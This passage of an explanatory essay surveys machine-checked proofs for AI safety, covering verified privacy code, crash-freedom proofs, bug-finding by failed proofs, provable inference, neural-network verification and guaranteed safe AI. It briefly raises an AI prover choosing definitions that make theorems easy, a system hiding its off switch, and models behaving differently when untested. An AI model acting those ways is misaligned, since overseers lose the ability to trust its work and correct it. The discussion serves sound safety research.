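So far, the people who wanted the theorem have mostly written the definitions themselves. Irving was an author of the debate paper, so he was well placed to judge whether the Lean version matched it. Duclaux and colleagues put their ten definitions in one file for outside readers, which is much better than leaving them scattered through 159,000 lines. But neither project had anything like mathlib's maintainers, who would ask whether a definition also suits other people's work.

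A larger project would need reviewers with different kinds of knowledge. A logician can check whether a formula expresses "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and a complexity theorist can check whether Irving's definitions count questions correctly. Judging whether an oracle is a good model of human judgement calls for people who have watched human judges decide real debates.

Software can reduce how much reviewers have to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that separates the definitions that affect a theorem's meaning from those used only in its proof, then shows reviewers what they still need to read. Its tests included projects in physics and cryptography, where experts in Lean may not know the subject's definitions well. AI safety has the same problem, and its experts may also disagree about the definitions.

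### Do AI provers change the answer?

AI provers have changed which precisely stated theorems are worth trying to machine-check. By a rough comparison with the pace of the Kepler project, 159,000 lines would have taken more than six work-years, and few research groups would have spent years on a single lemma about the length of proofs. If AI agents can do such work in months, machine-checking a theorem like logical induction's becomes a realistic project for a small team that can read the definitions.

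The forum user lunatic at large concluded from this that people who want AI systems to prove theorems about alignment should hurry to formalise the statements. Tau Ceti is one model for organising the rest of the work. However, its AI agents write definitions as well as proofs. For safety theorems, a person should approve each definition, because an AI system that is trying to finish a proof has a reason to prefer a definition that makes the theorem easy.

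AI provers could make it easier to test proposed definitions, though they can't settle what corrigibility or a goal is. A researcher could propose five definitions of corrigibility and ask for proofs of what each one permits. A proof that one definition allows a system to hide its off switch would be a good reason to drop it, and people could understand that result without reading the proof.

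## Can machine-checked proofs say anything about real AI systems?

Machine-checked proofs can establish facts about real AI systems as well as idealised ones. They are easiest to produce for the ordinary software around a model, and proofs about trained networks are much more limited. Any proof about what a system will do in the world relies on a mathematical description of that world, so its conclusion is only as reliable as that description.

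### Privacy code with a proof

Suppose a company publishes how many of its chatbot's users have asked about a certain illness. If the count is 40 before a person joins and 41 afterwards, anyone who knows when they joined can guess what they asked. Differential privacy is a way of preventing this by adding random noise to the count. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases t and t′ that differ in one row, and any set S of possible results,

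Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) ∈ S].

For example, the company could add 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on. It would publish 41 with probability 1/6 if the true count is 40, and 1/3 if the true count is 41. Any other published number is also twice as likely under one count as under the other, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. One published number therefore gives an outsider little evidence about the new user.

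Programmers have often generated the noise incorrectly. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which can represent only some of them. A noisy answer may therefore be possible with one true count and impossible with the other, which gives the secret away. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a Lean library that avoids this by calculating exactly with whole numbers. Its 12,000 lines of proof show that its programs draw noise from precisely the right distributions, and that adding the noise gives the promised privacy. One proof uses Fourier analysis from mathlib. Amazon Web Services uses the verified programs in its privacy products.

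The library also has theorems about combining results. If the company publishes two such counts, their values of ε add up, so the factor of 2 becomes 4.

These theorems are about the programs as written in Lean. Another program translates those programs into the code that Amazon runs, and the team kept this translation simple by using a small language with four basic operations. The computer must also supply good random bits, and somebody has to decide what a row represents. If each row is one conversation and a user has had ten, the factor for that user could be as high as 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The theorem would still be true, but its guarantee would apply to each conversation, when the company meant it to apply to each person.

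### Proofs about existing software

SampCert's developers wrote it so that it could be proved correct. Most software that AI systems depend on has no such proof, and until recently adding one took experts years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Such testing can try a billion inputs and still miss one that causes a crash, whereas a proof can cover every input.

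EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems about 239 test programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The theorems state that, for inputs under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs run to 180 million lines, more than ten times the length of Alpöge's library for the Riemann hypothesis.

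Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But the theorems only cover crashes, so an image library that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy them. They also don't directly cover the library on a phone with a different kind of processor, because the compiled code is different.

Anthropic's engineers have applied similar methods to the software that turns a model into an agent. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude formalise the Claude Agent SDK, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this good news but point out that Claude proved things about its own description of the code. If that description leaves out an error that can occur in the real program, the proofs won't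 reveal it.

AI systems do make such mistakes. Researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers' records identical. Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. An AI model's description of another system, ZooKeeper, stored votes in a set, so when a computer switched its vote from A to B, the set kept both. The real code replaces the first vote with the second. Descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

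A translator that follows fixed rules is safer than a language model here, because people can prove the rules correct once, and fixing a faulty rule fixes every program that used it. An easier test is to run the description and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. The strongest proofs cover the real code in full. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Experts spent years producing a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires.

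### What a failed proof can reveal

A failed attempt to prove a program correct can still be useful, because the step that won't go through may point to a bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tested this idea on logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Many logic bugs never cause a crash, so the usual automated tests miss them. The researchers tried four ways of using language models, and the simplest worked best.

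In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) identifies ordinary code review by an AI agent and informal proof as the two best methods for finding bugs. In an informal proof, Claude tries to argue in ordinary language that the code is correct. No kernel checks the argument, so even a successful proof doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. A failed attempt can still lead to a short program that anyone can run to demonstrate the bug.

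Claude found such a program when it tried to prove that safe Rust code never uses memory that has already been freed. Preventing this is the main promise of the Rust language. The five-line program contains a table of values and does the following:

1. It picks a row of the table and prepares to change one of the entries.
2. While working out which entry, it moves the whole row elsewhere and deletes it, which frees the memory.
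3. It then uses the entry, although the memory no longer belongs to it.

The compiler should have rejected this, but it failed to connect the second step with the first. The bug had been there since April 2019. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked people who knew the language to confirm the bug before he reported it.

The researchers used the same method to find more than 100 soundness bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the operating system. People rely on the verifier, as they do on Lean's kernel, to check code from untrusted sources. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers also found flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, a security component for chips.

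The researchers compared the methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Code review found 11 and informal proof found 8. When the researchers also told Claude which rules the code should obey, informal proof found all 21. Some of that improvement may have come from rules that hinted at the bugs, since the bugs were already known. But the result suggests that Claude's main difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do.

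### Proving which model replied

A person who sends a question to an AI company can't normally tell which model answers it. The company, or a service that passes the question on, could substitute a cheaper model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions built to detect such substitutions.

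The provider first publishes a commitment, a 6.5 MB file that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. It then sends a cryptographic proof with each reply, and the user's computer checks that the committed weights produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol:

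- Completeness: an honest provider's proof passes the check.
- Soundness: a dishonest provider has almost no chance of passing off another model's reply.
- Zero knowledge: the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, is about 19 MB and takes some 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof takes much more computation. Per graphics processor, FlashProve was about 72 times slower than ordinary software running the same model, so a company is unlikely to use it for every conversation yet.

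Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so a person has to compare them. One of the two programs that check the proofs is written in Lean, and the team has proved that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. That program is slow, so people would use a faster one written in C++, which gave the same results as the Lean program on every test.

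FlashProve works at this size because the theorem doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The proof shows that a specific set of weights produced a reply, which may still be false or harmful.

### Bounding a network's outputs

To prove something about what a network has learned, researchers usually choose a set of inputs and show that the outputs stay within certain limits. Take a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

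- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- output y = a + b

Can y exceed 1.5? The simplest method calculates a range of possible values at each layer. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to answer the question, because calculating the ranges of a and b separately ignores that they depend on the same x and can't both be large.

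A better method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on x by bounding it from above with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 1, which proves that y never exceeds 1.5.

Straight lines are not always accurate enough, so the best programs also split the problem into cases. If x is negative, a is 0 and y = b, which is at most 1. If x is positive, b is 0 and y = a, which is also at most 1. But each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce over a quadrillion. Most of the work in the field goes into avoiding these cases.

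For an image classifier, the set of inputs might be every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. The theorem would be that the network gives all of them the same label. It wouldn't show that the label is right, or cover a photograph taken from another angle.

Researchers compare their programs at an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Some examples show the range of sizes:

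| Network's task | Parameters | Numbers the input can vary in |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Classifying images, with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images, with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition, not of the networks the programs managed to verify. The largest, VGGNet16, had only 18 problems, and several teams did not attempt them. Llama 4 Maverick has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet16.

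Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. A small change to every pixel gives a picture that looks the same, but there is no equally simple way to describe all the sentences that mean the same thing. To verify a property such as "never deceives the user", someone would first have to state it as a condition on the network's output.

The competition also relies on trust in a way that a Lean project doesn't. A program must support a reported violation with an input that demonstrates it, but it can report that a property holds without providing a proof that others can check. A false claim that a property holds may therefore go unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. The organisers discourage guessing by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and giving only 10 for a correct one. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples meant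 to expose programs that make such false claims.

Rounding is another problem. Many verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer rounds at every step. If an output is extremely close to the limit, whether it breaks the rule can depend on which software runs the network. This year the organisers fixed the software version and tightened the rules for counterexamples. They acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software.

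### Understanding a network well enough to prove something

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried another approach in 2024, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross and his colleagues wanted to use an explanation of that algorithm to prove that the network is accurate over all its possible inputs.

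Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. This counts as a proof, but it requires no understanding of how the network works and soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

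A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. These transformers mostly work by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that gets the most. A proof that shows from the weights that this holds by a wide enough margin can cover many inputs at once. The researchers created 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but for the same length, a more accurate explanation of the network gave a better guarantee.

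The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they will mostly cancel out and add up to about 1. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. Over several layers, these allowances can grow until the guarantee is worthless.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, again including Gross, later extended the method to other small networks, which combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took about a third as long as testing all 14,400 pairs. Earlier explanations of the same networks had given no useful guarantee, so the proof was a good test of how well the researchers understood them. But networks this small can be tested on every pair without a proof, and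 the method is still far from working on a language model.

Gross and Agrawal also worked on Anthropic's October proofs. Those proofs cover far more code, but people wrote that code, with functions and data structures that a proof can be organized around. A trained network doesn't come with comparable parts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The proposal requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

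Imagine an AI system that controls the gate of a reservoir. The world model might be that rain raises the water by at most 10 cm an hour and that an open gate lowers it by 15 cm. The specification is that the water must never rise above 490 cm. A simple safety rule opens the gate whenever the level is above 480 cm. In Lean, the claim that this works for any hour would be:

```
theorem stays_safe (level rain : ℤ)
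    (h₁ : level ≤ 490) (h₂ : rain ≤ 10) :
    (if level > 480 then level + rain - 15
      else level + rain) ≤ 490 := by
  split <;> omega
```

The last line makes Lean split the proof into two cases, gate open and gate closed, and do the arithmetic for each. With the gate open, the level is at most 490 + 10 − 15 = 485. With it closed, the level is at most 480 + 10 = 490. So if the water starts at a safe level, it stays safe in every later hour.

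An AI system of any complexity could decide when to release water for electricity, while a few lines of ordinary code open the gate whenever the water is above 480 cm, regardless of the system's output. The proof covers those few lines, so nobody has to analyse the AI system.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. Its plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to produce solutions with proofs, and test them in areas such as electricity grids.

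### The critics and the reply

The proof about the reservoir is valid, but a storm could still raise the water by 30 cm in an hour, or a fallen tree could jam the gate. The specification also doesn't mention the people downstream, whom a sudden release might endanger.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that their conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Engineers can model a gate fairly well. But the dangers that most worry people, such as an AI system helping to create a pathogen, depend on biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model nearly as precisely. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the current state of the world. Dickson also doubted that AI would overcome these problems soon enough to help.

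Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model only has to allow for everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will. If the engineers change the maximum rainfall in the model from 10 to 30 cm, the theorem about the reservoir becomes false, because the water can then rise by 15 cm an hour with the gate open. They would learn before the storm arrives that they need a bigger gate. The system can also compare the world with the model while it runs, and switch to a safe mode if the two don't match. AI can help people write the models and specifications.

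This reply is convincing for limited tasks in settings that engineers understand well, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. A model that allowed for everything those people might do with the assistant's answers would rule out almost nothing, so the verifier could prove very little.

Progress since 2024 supports each side on a different point. Anthropic's October proofs show that AI can do proof work on a scale that people could not have managed, as the proposers expected. However, the "world" in those proofs was a processor and an operating system, which engineers had designed and documented. Tolmach and Klaus think that specification and modelling have become the main bottleneck because proofs now take less effort, and this is where Dickson saw the difficulty.

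It is also unclear whether AI can take over writing the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, in which language models wrote specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other language models, used as judges, missed a quarter of these failures.

### What can be checked in an experiment?

Much of what people know about the safety of AI systems comes from experiments. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 prompts and label 30 of its replies deceptive. Lean could verify that 30 out of 1,000 is 3%, but not that the model deceives people 3% of the time.

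Mathematics can provide part of the argument. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem of probability, there is at least a 95% chance that the observed rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. A proof assistant can check this theorem, but the theorem applies only if the researchers drew the prompts independently and at random from the situations they care about. No proof can show that next year's users will ask similar questions, or that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Someone also has to decide how to distinguish deception from an honest mistake.

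The rest of the study offers more scope for mechanical checks:

| Part of the study | What a computer could check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | The named model produced each one | Whether the prompts resemble real use |
| Labels | Every reply has exactly one label | Whether the labels are right |
| Data handling | No reply was lost or counted twice | Whether there was good reason to exclude any |
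| Statistics | The formula follows from its assumptions, and the code calculates it correctly | Whether the assumptions hold |

FlashProve could already handle the first row for a study of this size. If each request had 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take up about 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take less than five hours.

Errors in the software are a danger even when researchers use popular packages. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that works out what a piece of code should do and then tests it on many generated inputs. The agent found that a random number generator in NumPy, a package scientists use constantly, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones. In another package, a function meant to divide data into chunks returned the first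 chunk over and over, so a researcher who used it could have analysed the same few records repeatedly without noticing.

These were tests rather than proofs, and the agent raised many false alarms. The researchers reviewed 50 of its 984 reports and found that 56% described real bugs. The agent later reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The function's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use an older calendar.

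Choosing the right property is difficult even for simple code. To illustrate their method, Maaz and colleagues test a sorting function by checking that no item in its output is larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test. A complete specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

The same problem affects benchmarks that measure how well AI systems write code, since a wrong program can pass every test. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) describes an open-source tool that converts existing tests into formal-verification tasks. These tasks catch some faulty solutions that the tests miss. A benchmark score based on proofs would be better evidence that the programs were correct, though it wouldn't show how well the AI system would do on other work.
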